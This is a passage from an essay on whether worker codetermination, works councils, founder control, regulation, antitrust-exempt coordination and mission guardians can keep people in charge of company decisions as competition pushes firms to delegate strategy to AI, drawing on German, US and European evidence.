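Critics of codetermination long predicted that it would ruin companies. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that workers who gained control of a company would turn its assets into pay and perks, and that investors would stop supplying capital. A narrower version of this argument is the "hold-up" problem. Once a company has bought a machine, it cannot get the money back, so workers with enough power can demand a share of what the machine earns. The company foresees this, so it doesn't buy the machine.

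Let *R* be what the machine earns, *C* what it costs and *x* the share of its earnings that workers can claim. If the machine has no resale value, the company buys it only if

(1 − *x*) × *R* > *C*

Suppose a machine costs the washing machine maker $10 million and will earn $14 million. If workers can claim 20% of the earnings, the company keeps $11.2 million and buys the machine. If they can claim 40%, the company keeps $8.4 million and doesn't buy it, even though the machine would have created $4 million of value to share.

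If codetermination worked this way, worker directors would slow the adoption of both machines and AI. They might keep decisions with people by making the company too poor to compete.

### The German reform of 1994

A change in German law made it possible to test the prediction. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform ended this requirement for companies incorporated after August 10 of that year, unless they reached 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their worker directors permanently.

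In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared stock corporations founded shortly before the cutoff with others founded shortly after it. The older companies might have differed just because of their age, so the researchers made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. If, for example, older stock corporations had 50% more capital than younger ones and older limited liability companies had 5% more, worker directors would account for roughly 45 percentage points of the gap. The researchers found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to escape the rule.

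| Outcome | Effect of giving workers a third of the seats |
|---|---|
| Long-term capital, such as buildings and machines | 40–50% higher |
| Pay, allowing for differences between workers | Estimated at 0.5–1.2% higher, but possibly unchanged |
| Value produced in-house, as a share of sales | Up about 16 percentage points, from 43% |
| Value added per employee | 16–21% higher |
| Number of employees | Perhaps slightly higher |
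| Profitability | No clear effect |

The rise in in-house production means that companies with worker directors outsourced less. Their workforces also shifted somewhat toward skilled jobs.

The size of the capital effect is less certain than its direction. In their 2026 review, Jäger and Schoefer say only that capital intensity was, if anything, slightly higher. They are more certain about wages, ruling out an increase of more than about 4%. Most companies in the study were unlisted, so it provides little evidence about worker directors in companies that face activist investors.

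The hold-up prediction failed at its first step, because workers did not use their board seats to take a larger share of earnings. Worker directors do not set wages, and they hold a minority of the votes. Jäger and colleagues also show that the incentive can reverse when workers have a say over investment. In the example above, workers who can claim 40% of the machine's earnings would receive $5.6 million without paying any of its cost. They would want the company to buy it even if it earned only $9 million and lost money for shareholders. Some of the extra capital might therefore come from workers steering cash from dividends into machines. A more favorable explanation is that regular contact on the board helped both sides trust each other enough to invest.

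Either way, workers with some power over a company did not keep new machinery out, which gives little reason to hope that worker directors would resist AI.

### Other countries

Studies from other countries also find small effects. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly afterwards and productivity rose more, according to Jäger and Schoefer. They report similar results for large French companies, which had to admit worker directors to their boards from 2015, although French labor relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones. A comparison of ten major reforms across 14 European countries found no significant effect on growth in wages, productivity or income per person, but country-level estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

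Jäger and Schoefer suggest that codetermination changes little because it gives workers little power. Many European managers already consult their staff informally, and unions and labor law cover much of the rest. The studies therefore show that weak worker representation does no harm, but they cannot show what would happen if workers could overrule shareholders on strategy.

### Robots in plants with and without works councils

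Works councils have firmer powers than worker directors, and the best evidence on how they handle automation concerns industrial robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, combined a survey of about 15,000 German workplaces with the social security records of their employees. They paired production workers in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in similar plants that had never used robots. Plants with a works council were matched only with others that had one. The sample was 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

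About 12% of the workers had left their plant after three years. In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant installed robots than if it did not. In plants without a works council, robots did not make workers more likely to stay, and three years after the robots arrived, workers over 55 were about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job anywhere.

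On average, works councils made no difference to wages when robots arrived. But they seem to have prevented pay cuts for workers doing routine manual tasks, who earned about 3.5% more than they otherwise would have.

The works councils helped people keep their jobs only where employers could easily replace them. Where workers were scarce, companies kept their staff with or without a council. This is a warning about AI, because a works council adds most when a company has a strong reason to dismiss people, and a company whose AI can do the work always has one.

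Plants with works councils used about as many robots per worker as plants without them, but their robots were better. They also trained a larger share of their workers, and the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to nearly 15 while the robots were being installed, then mostly closed. Before they installed robots, plants with works councils were about 12% more productive, a difference that could have been due to chance. Afterwards they were about 30% more productive. In a press release from the research institute ZEW, *Technologisation*, Schlenker credits the councils with making sure that companies chose suitable robots and trained people to use them. The plants with works councils may also have had better managers, and Findeisen and colleagues do not claim that the councils caused the gain.

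They also find no evidence that works councils stopped companies from adopting robots. On average, 1.6% of the plants adopted robots for the first time in those years, and the figure was about 0.4 percentage points lower at plants with a works council. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable reduction.

Findeisen and colleagues explain the productivity gains by supposing that works councils make companies count the harm to workers. Suppose a robot would save the washing machine maker $1 million, but retraining or compensating the workers it displaces would cost $1.2 million. A company that can dismiss the workers without doing either would install the robot, while one with a works council would not. If the robot saved $3 million, both would install it. By the same logic, a works council would keep out AI that is only slightly profitable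 and let in AI that is highly profitable. But the argument that competition forces companies to delegate control is about highly profitable AI.

### AI in German workplaces

Researchers know much less about AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, which describes a project on German works councils, calls the question largely unstudied. Gasparro and Wiemann's *Nutzung und Verwendung von KI* (2026) found that workplaces in Baden-Württemberg with a works council use AI more often than those without. Works councils may not be the cause, because companies that have them may also tend to adopt new technology early. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that works councils generally keep AI out.

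The most detailed survey, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026), covers only companies with works councils. It draws on 2025 responses from managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. The share of companies using AI in normal operations had risen from 50% to 62% in a year. About half of the works councils said managers regularly involved them in introducing new technology, and the other half said they had to fight for their existing legal rights.

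Works councils have the least influence when a company plans technology, which is the most important stage because the company then chooses what a system will decide. Managers involved 35% of works councils in planning technology and 53% in introducing it. Only 17% of the councils had used their legal right to hire an outside expert on AI at the company's expense. In 28% of cases, managers and works councils disagreed about which software counted as AI.

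But works councils are learning. Four companies had an agreement specifically on AI in 2024, and 31 did a year later. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, advises employers to write such agreements for categories of use rather than named products, so that the agreements outlast any one system. A works council could use the same approach to require that a person decide every dismissal or transfer, whatever software the company uses.

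AI had eliminated few jobs so far. About a third of managers and works council members saw a slight decline in employment. Of the companies that reported productivity gains from AI, 40% had used some of the gains to cut staff, while 82% had used them to improve products and reduce errors. Böckler Impuls (2026), a magazine from a foundation linked to German unions, reports on a larger survey of workplaces with employee representatives. In private companies that had introduced AI, only 5.5% of works councils expected it to cut jobs, and 12.5% expected it to create them. Neither survey has a comparison group, so it is unclear whether works councils prevented job losses or there were few to prevent.

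Consultation takes time, which could matter if rivals move faster. In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski accepts that consultation can slow a rollout, but considers the lost time a valuable investment in the company's "social sustainability". A manufacturer would rarely lose customers over a delay of a few months, but the same delay would be more serious for a software company whose rivals release something new every few weeks.

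### Volkswagen's plants

Volkswagen gives its workers about as much power as any large company does. They hold half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which has a fifth of the votes at shareholder meetings and usually cares about local jobs, fills two more. Together, the workers and the state can outvote the other shareholders' representatives. A special law also requires a two-thirds vote of the supervisory board to build or move a plant.

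In September 2024 Volkswagen warned that it might close factories in Germany for the first time and canceled a job guarantee dating from 1994. Demand in Europe was weak, and Chinese rivals were taking its customers in China. The head of the works council said managers wanted to shut at least three plants and cut pay by 10%. About 100,000 workers joined short strikes in December.

The two sides settled just before Christmas. Volkswagen dropped its plans for immediate plant closures and promised no compulsory layoffs before the end of 2030. In return, workers gave up pay rises and some bonuses, and accepted the loss of more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 through retirement and voluntary departures. The company also planned to build about 700,000 fewer cars a year in Germany. Its small Dresden plant stopped making cars a year later.

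Workers therefore changed how Volkswagen shrank but could not prevent it from shrinking. The union IG Metall deserves some of the credit, because German works councils may not call strikes. Jäger and colleagues describe similar bargains in earlier recessions, when German works councils often accepted lower pay or shorter hours in exchange for a promise of no layoffs.

The washing machine maker's workers could hardly have a stronger position, and they might well save the fifth factory for some years. But Volkswagen's workers were defending plants and jobs, and their demands would have been much the same whether a person or a machine had drawn up the closure plan.

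### Companies that employees own

Employee ownership does not always give workers control. In many American employee-owned companies, a trust holds the shares for the staff. A trustee, often chosen by the board, votes most of the shares, and employees vote directly only on a few large matters such as a merger. Members of a worker cooperative have more power because they elect the board, with one vote each.

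There is little direct evidence on whether employee-owned companies automate differently from other companies. Jäger and colleagues cite research by Burdín and Dean on Uruguay, where worker-run companies tended to cut pay or hours rather than jobs in bad times. This suggests a cooperative would be slower than other companies to replace its members with AI.

A worker-owned company would have less reason to protect a handful of planners. Suppose the washing machine maker had 5,000 worker-owners, and suppose an AI system that replaced ten planners raised profits by $100 million a year. Each owner would gain about $20,000 a year, and the company could afford to pay the ten planners generously to leave. Owners who want to keep their own assembly line jobs might still vote for this.

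Worker ownership does not bring in customers either. Fagor, a Spanish cooperative that made washing machines and other household appliances, had more than 5,000 employees when it failed in 2013. Members had accepted pay cuts, and the other cooperatives in its group, Mondragon, had lent it money until they decided to stop. Mondragon found new work for many of the members.

### Whether representatives would defend human decisions

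The evidence shows that worker representatives protect jobs, training and working conditions. An AI system that ran the company's strategy might not threaten any of these. If managers promised no layoffs until 2035 in exchange for letting AI allocate production among the factories, the works council would have good reason to accept. If human planners had missed a way to save the fifth factory and the system found it, the council might even campaign for the system.

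German law also weakens works councils' motive to resist handing control to AI, because the councils do not represent senior executives, the employees most likely to lose their role if AI takes over strategy. A council that has argued with a head of manufacturing for years may be slow to defend his job. Senior executives have a separate committee with fewer powers, and one of the workers' seats on the largest companies' boards.

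Worker representatives have some reasons to prefer human managers. They can bargain with a person, appeal to her sense of fairness or embarrass her in the local newspaper. They may also distrust a vendor's model that weighs jobs against profits in ways they cannot see. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, works council members were somewhat more likely than managers to fear that AI would reduce employees' freedom to make decisions. This fear concerns decisions on the shop floor, but people who object to taking orders from software may also object to it setting the company's direction.

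The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, from a union-linked project, proposes tools that would help works councils act on such concerns. It distinguishes technology that assists people from technology to which they delegate, and suggests checklists and structured talks for agreeing on a system's design in advance. If works councils routinely asked which decisions a system would make, managers would have to answer before they bought it. Worker directors could ask the supervisory board the same question. Works councils and worker directors could make delegation visible, which few other structures do, even if they then agreed to it.

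Codetermination would keep decisions with people mainly when workers expect people to treat them better than the AI system would. It would probably work best for decisions about individual employees, where works councils have a veto and workers have the most to fear, and worst for decisions about investment and acquisitions.

### Avoidance and shrinking coverage

German companies can also avoid worker directors by becoming a European company, or SE, a legal form available across the European Union. The company negotiates board representation with its employees when it converts, and if they cannot agree, it generally keeps its previous arrangement. A company that converts with 450 employees and no worker directors can therefore grow to 10,000 employees without adding worker directors. Some companies instead use a foreign legal form to which the German rules don't apply.

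Jäger and Schoefer point out that companies do not cluster just below the sizes at which codetermination begins, and take this as a sign that it burdens them little. But companies can also avoid codetermination by changing their legal form, and those that do have no need to stop growing, so their avoidance would not show up as clustering. Owners may also accept workers holding a third of the seats but dislike giving up half.

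The European Union plans another company form, "EU Inc.", which may give companies a further way to avoid codetermination. The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung warns in *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* that the plan would seriously threaten codetermination.

Changing a company's legal form does not remove its works councils, but a council exists only if employees take the initiative to elect one. According to sources cited by Findeisen and colleagues, 41% of German workers had a works council in 2015, ranging from 9% in workplaces with up to 50 employees to 89% in those with more than 500. In western Germany, about half of private-sector workers had one in the mid-1990s. AI may reduce coverage further if it lets small companies do work that used to require large ones.

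In September 2026, employers called for limits on works councils' participation and for faster procedures, so that companies could act more freely in a crisis or restructuring (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). IG Metall rejected the proposal (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). In December, the national union and employer federations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of codetermination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

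Unions also doubt that works councils can limit the risks of AI on their own. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labor law institute at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best, but that standards covering more than a single company will be indispensable in the medium term. Such standards would also bind competitors, so a company that kept people in charge would be at less of a disadvantage.

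Under some German court rulings, a company that delegates enough local decisions to AI can leave a site without a works council that might have objected to the delegation. Some companies use apps or AI to plan shifts, assign jobs and handle sick notes, with no human managers on site. According to *No works council election for app/AI organisations*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, regional labor courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg have held that employees cannot elect a works council for such a site, because the law requires local management and instructions from software do not count. The workers may still be able to vote in a larger unit that has human managers.

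## Competition for customers, and whether shielded firms survive it

A founder with most of the votes can refuse to let AI run a company, and a works council can delay the change. Neither can stop customers from buying from a rival that has used AI to lower its prices. If enough customers leave, the company closes, whatever its charter requires. Economists have argued since 1950 about how reliably markets remove companies this way.

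### Alchian's selection argument

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) makes the classic argument that companies that make profits stay in business and those that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. Economists usually assumed that companies maximize profit, and Alchian agreed with critics that managers know too little about the future to do so. But he thought economists could still predict which kinds of company would survive.

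Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon, the only people still traveling are on that road, although none of them chose it for its gas.

By the same logic, an industry could end up run by AI even if no board ever changed its mind. Suppose some companies delegate from the start and earn profits, while the others keep people in charge and make losses. Eventually only the companies that delegated will be left.

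Competition for customers can drive out firms that don't delegate control to AI only if some other company does delegate, delegating makes that company more profitable than its rivals, and companies that make losses eventually run out of money.

In Alchian's account, a company needs some profit to survive, not the highest possible profit, and it competes only with the rivals it actually has. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Milton Friedman's better-known version of the argument, from 1953, treats surviving companies as if they maximized profit. If Friedman is right, a company cannot survive with any human review that lowers its profit, whereas Alchian's account allows for some, depending on how efficient the company's rivals are.

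Alchian also gives luck a large role. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If hundreds of companies let AI set their strategy, a few might likewise do well for a decade by chance.

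Other companies might then copy companies that delegate control to AI. Alchian expected managers to imitate whatever successful companies visibly have in common, partly because a manager who follows convention has an excuse if things go wrong. Delegation could therefore spread through an industry before anyone knew whether it was profitable.

### When rivals cut their prices

Suppose a refrigerator maker has revenue of $1,000 million a year and costs of $880 million. Its rivals let AI make their strategic decisions, their costs fall, and they cut their prices. The refrigerator maker matches the cuts and sells as many refrigerators as before. If *R* is its original revenue, *C* its costs and *x* the fall in prices, its profit is now

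*R* × (1 − *x*) − *C*

| Fall in prices | Revenue | Profit or loss | How long reserves of $90 million last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $120 million | Not needed |
| 5% | $950 million | $70 million | Not needed |
| 12% | $880 million | Zero | Not needed |
| 15% | $850 million | Loss of $30 million | 3 years |
| 20% | $800 million | Loss of $80 million | Just over 1 year |

The formula does not include voting control, so after a 15% fall in prices the company loses $30 million a year whether its founder has 90% of the votes or none.

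Voting control does matter after a 5% fall in prices. The company still earns $70 million, but its shareholders may notice that rivals earn more and replace the directors. A founder who controls the votes can accept the lower profit. Governance can therefore protect human decisions until prices have fallen by 12%. Beyond that point, the company needs money, and its owners could supply $30 million a year to keep it going, but a founder with a tenth of the equity cannot make the other shareholders contribute.

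The company could still automate work while leaving strategic decisions to people. Suppose that 12 points of the 15% fall come from automating work and only 3 from letting AI make strategic decisions. By automating the same work, the refrigerator maker would cut its costs by $120 million, to $760 million. It would then earn $90 million a year, and keeping people in charge would cost it $30 million a year in lost profit. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that automated work may move too fast for people to direct. The gap could also widen, and if it grew by another two points of revenue each year, the $90 million would be gone in less than five years.

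Nobody has measured what companies gain from delegating strategy rather than work, so the size of the gap is unknown. Automating work has an obvious effect on costs. Better strategic decisions might be worth more, but their effect would be harder to see in a product's price.

### Why selection can be slow or fail

Alchian's critics doubted that competition is as intense as he supposed. Edith Penrose objected in the early 1950s that his argument assumes this intensity, as Garcia Gojon (2023) recounts in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*. A company with few rivals may never face enough competition to threaten its survival.

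Outside funding can also keep a weak company in business. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models an economy in which companies can invest only what they have earned. A company that maximizes profit then drives out one that earns consistently lower returns, if their owners are equally patient. This may not happen once the model includes investors who disagree about which companies will do well, because investors with mistaken beliefs may keep funding unprofitable companies. Those investors' own wealth may even grow.

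Investors who admire human judgment might support a company that keeps people in charge, and investors excited about AI might support one that has delegated control to it badly.

Maximizing profit is not always the best way to survive. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes research by Dutta and Radner on companies whose profits are partly random. A company that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out any cash above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A company that keeps more cash earns less for its owners but is more likely to last.

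Human review could have a similar benefit if it prevents rare, ruinous mistakes. Suppose an AI system running a company alone has a 2% chance each year of making a mistake that destroys it. The company then has about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. If review halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to 74%. But the company must be able to afford review while competing with rivals that skip it, have not yet failed, and charge less.

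### How long less productive companies last

Inefficient producers are common, even in ordinary manufacturing. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Roughly 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag carries over from one year to the next. At 80%, a plant that is 10% behind would on average still be about 3% behind after five years.

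Less productive plants are more likely to close, but strong demand can keep them open. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied makers of simple products such as concrete, sugar and ice, where they could measure a plant's efficiency separately from its prices. Both efficiency and demand affected survival, and demand mattered more. A concrete plant with no competitor nearby, for example, can stay open despite high costs.

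Lenders can keep companies going too. Banerjee and Hofmann's *The Rise of Zombie Firms* (2018) counts listed companies at least ten years old whose profits have not covered their interest payments for three years in a row. In 14 advanced economies, their share rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to about 12% in 2016. Low interest rates probably helped, so such companies may find it harder to survive when borrowing is expensive.

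These findings suggest that a company slightly less efficient than its rivals could keep people in charge for years, perhaps decades. But most of the plants trailed rivals that used broadly similar methods, whereas a company that refuses to delegate might fall further behind every year if AI keeps improving.

### Takeover protection and competition

The best evidence on how competition for customers interacts with corporate governance comes from *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009). Giroud and Mueller studied the same 30 state laws as Bertrand and Mullainathan, which made hostile takeovers harder, and tested whether the laws' effect depended on a company's industry. Their data covered 10,960 US companies from 1976 to 1995.

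To measure competition, they added up the squares of the market shares in each industry. An industry with ten equal companies scores 0.1 and one with two equal companies scores 0.5, so a higher score normally means weaker competition. They then compared companies' return on assets (yearly operating profit before depreciation as a share of total assets), which averaged 7.4% across the sample.

| Industries | Average score on the index | Change in return on assets after the laws |
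|---|---|---|
| Most competitive fifth | 0.067 | Down 0.1 percentage points |
| All industries | 0.225 | Down 0.6 percentage points |
| Least competitive fifth | 0.479 | Down 1.5 percentage points |

In highly competitive industries, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In less competitive ones, companies spent more on supplies, overheads and wages, though the wage data were patchy. They did not invest more or buy more companies. This fits Bertrand and Mullainathan's idea of managers who want a quiet life.

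Investors seem to have expected this pattern. Giroud and Mueller found early newspaper reports on 19 of the laws and examined share prices over two days around each report. Shares fell by 0.67% in the least competitive third of industries and hardly moved in the most competitive third.

Giroud and Mueller found much the same pattern when they looked only at companies present throughout 1981 to 1995. Competition therefore seems to have led managers to keep costs down, rather than just removing the companies whose managers relaxed. A board that wanted to keep people in charge might likewise give in to pressure to delegate control to AI well before its company made a loss.

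The antitakeover laws reduced takeovers significantly only in competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller suggest that in less competitive industries, the laws made takeovers more expensive but also led managers to waste more, which gave buyers more to gain from a takeover, and the two effects canceled out. Partial protection from takeovers can therefore also attract buyers.

### How much slack a shield can create

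Suppose the washing machine maker has $2 billion in assets. A fall of 1.5 percentage points in its return on assets would cost it $30 million a year, while a fall of 0.1 points would cost it $2 million. The factory it wants to keep open loses $20 million a year. By this rough measure, protection from takeovers would give the company enough slack to keep the factory open in the least competitive industries but not in the most competitive ones.

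These figures are averages of what managers gave up, and some could have given up more. A founder who controls the votes is also much safer than managers protected by a state law, so she might accept a larger loss where competition is weak, though her extra votes would probably make little difference where it is strong. Critics of research on these laws argue that poison pills already protected most companies. If so, the figures are weak evidence of what a real shield would do.

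The study also measures changes in slack rather than the total amount. In their 2007 draft, Giroud and Mueller presented the results as support for the view that managers in competitive industries have no slack. In the 2009 version, they accepted that every industry probably has some slack that takeover laws do not affect. A company in a competitive industry may therefore be able to pay for a $300,000 review of a major decision, even if it cannot afford to keep refusing what its AI system proposes.

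### Where slack is likely to last

| Source of slack | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | A drug company with a patent | The patent expires, or AI helps rivals to find another drug |
| Regulated prices | An electricity network whose regulator lets it recover its costs | The regulator decides that human review is an unnecessary cost |
| Customers who pay for human judgment | A private bank whose clients want a person to choose their investments | Clients decide that a cheaper AI service is as good |

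Market power is probably the most important of these, but it gives directors slack only if the owners cannot take it away. A patent holder with an ordinary share structure could still attract an activist investor. But a founder who controls such a company can use its profits to keep people in charge for as long as the patent lasts. AI might shorten that time by making it cheaper for new competitors to design products and enter the market.

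Regulation can help even in a competitive industry if it applies to every company. If the law required a qualified person to approve each plant closure, no washing machine maker would gain an advantage by skipping the approval. But that person might still sign whatever the AI system proposed, and foreign rivals might not have to follow the rule.

Customers' willingness to pay is the least certain source. In the refrigerator example, keeping people in charge cost $30 million a year on revenue of $850 million, so customers would have to pay about 3.5% more to cover it. Some people pay extra for handmade furniture, but they can see that a person made it. A label certifying that people had chosen the company's factories would be harder to explain. A private bank's clients pay for a person to do the work, but they may not care whether the bank uses AI to decide which branches to close.

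Slack is least likely to last where products are nearly identical (standard screws, for example), customers can switch easily, and rivals can quickly copy a cheaper method.

Competition can also weaken human review at wealthy companies. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines public documents and reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that faster development leaves less time for ethical review, and that reviewers may be able to advise on a release but not stop it. The study describes how a review process can remain in place after losing its influence. It cannot show whether competition was the cause, because all four companies face intense competition and there is no comparison group.

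### Strine's case for regulation

If competition limits what a single company can do, rules that bind all companies may work better than governance within each one. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) makes this case. As chief justice of Delaware, Strine helped shape the law that governs most large US companies, but he does not expect corporate governance alone to make them use AI responsibly. He points to institutional investors, who press managers for quick returns, and to cross-border competition, which he says is stronger than ever. He compares companies to soccer players in a badly refereed match, where even the cleanest players start fouling to survive.

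Strine's main principle is that nobody should deploy AI unless a human is responsible for it. He proposes that companies at first be strictly liable for harm their AI causes, meaning they must pay even if they were not careless. Later, the law might excuse a company that could prove its system was safer and more reliable than human decisions alone. If a company ran the AI through a subsidiary that could not pay, courts would trace the subsidiary's ownership upward until they found people and enough money to cover the harm.

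Strict liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause by delegating control to AI. Suppose letting AI run a chemical plant saves its owner $50 million a year but causes accidents that cost the neighbors $60 million a year. The owner gains if the neighbors bear that cost, but loses $10 million a year if it has to compensate them. Its rivals would face the same liability, so a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage.

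Strict liability would discourage careless delegation to AI, but many strategic decisions cause no harm that a court would recognize. A town that loses a factory usually has no claim against the company that closed it, whether a person or an AI system made the decision. Strict liability would also give companies no reason to keep people in charge once AI caused fewer accidents.

Strine also suggests that directors see for themselves how the company uses AI to make money, and set up a committee that understands the industry and can monitor the risks. He wants them to test their own decisions with AI but not defer to it blindly. These steps would improve a board's review, but they would not protect its company from a cheaper rival.

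International rules would have to deal with those rivals. Strine hopes that the EU, the United States and other rich countries will agree on similar standards, and warns that small countries may attract AI companies by promising them little liability. He saw a basis for agreement in the EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which makes agreement harder. Companies also lobby against rules they dislike, so Strine would prohibit corporate political spending unless a large majority of shareholders approved a plan for it.

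### Agreements among rivals

Companies could instead agree with one another to keep people in charge. In the earlier example, two washing machine makers both lost money by dropping review, so both would gain from such an agreement. But it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement that keeps washing machine prices high would be easy to challenge.

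A safety motive may not protect an agreement among companies to keep people in charge from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement by saying that competition made delegating control to AI dangerous.

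A lawsuit may clarify how far AI companies can go in cooperating to slow down AI development. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

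The plaintiffs object to private agreements that replace competition. Fortune reports in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so by their reasoning Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run would be lawful if it acted alone.

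*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), evidence that competitors acted alike is not enough, so the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that there was an agreement and not just several executives expressing similar views.

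The complaint also cites a statement, signed in July, in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories had an interest in how people saw their employers, but they were also close to the decisions. Their statement is some evidence that companies feel unable to slow down alone, although it concerns the speed of AI research rather than who sets a company's strategy.

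### The dispute over an exemption

Congress could exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they can coordinate. Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies have also asked federal regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The term reflects a fear that the leading companies would use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors.

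Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questions whether AI companies are sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to organize safety talks.

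The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows such work or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Sharing a test of whether human reviewers notice planted errors would probably carry little legal risk. Agreeing to keep people in charge of pricing or investment would be much riskier, because it would limit how the companies compete.

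Collective bargaining can also bind competitors to the same limits on AI, since US antitrust law generally lets a union negotiate one contract with several competing employers. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won limits on AI from the major Hollywood studios, which bargained together. The studios may not treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it. Each studio knew that its main rivals had accepted the same limits. The contract protects writers' work, but it doesn't stop executives from letting AI choose which films to make.

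## Trusts and foundations that can overrule investors: OpenAI and Anthropic

A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by investors, that can overrule them for the sake of the company's mission. OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission guardians and are handing a growing share of their research to AI, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a company's governance can keep people in charge.

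Fried and Reiter (2026) make the most detailed criticism of such guardians in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. They call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody hires them, pays them for results or can easily dismiss them. A guardian's pay cannot be tied to benefiting humanity in the way that a chief executive's pay can be tied to the share price.

Most critics expect guardians to do too little. The company needs investors' money, and its founders and employees usually own shares, so everyone around the guardians wants them not to interfere with profits. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Because guardians answer to nobody, they can start a fight that costs investors heavily and leaves the mission worse off. They call this "double trouble". They say only three companies have ever had such guardians, and they find double trouble at two of them.

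### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's social mission and brand to a separate board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance, but it could not remove nine of the board's eleven directors, who chose their own successors.

For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. This is almost exactly the washing machine maker's decision about its fifth factory, and the guardians won even though Unilever controlled operations. (The story comes from a lawsuit in which the board was suing Unilever, so the board had reason to play up its influence.)

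The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objection, that it would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board did not want the ice cream sold in the West Bank. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor got involved, and the board took Unilever to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the places the board had wanted to leave. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

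Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But investors had other reasons to sell, such as Unilever's failed attempt in January 2022 to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

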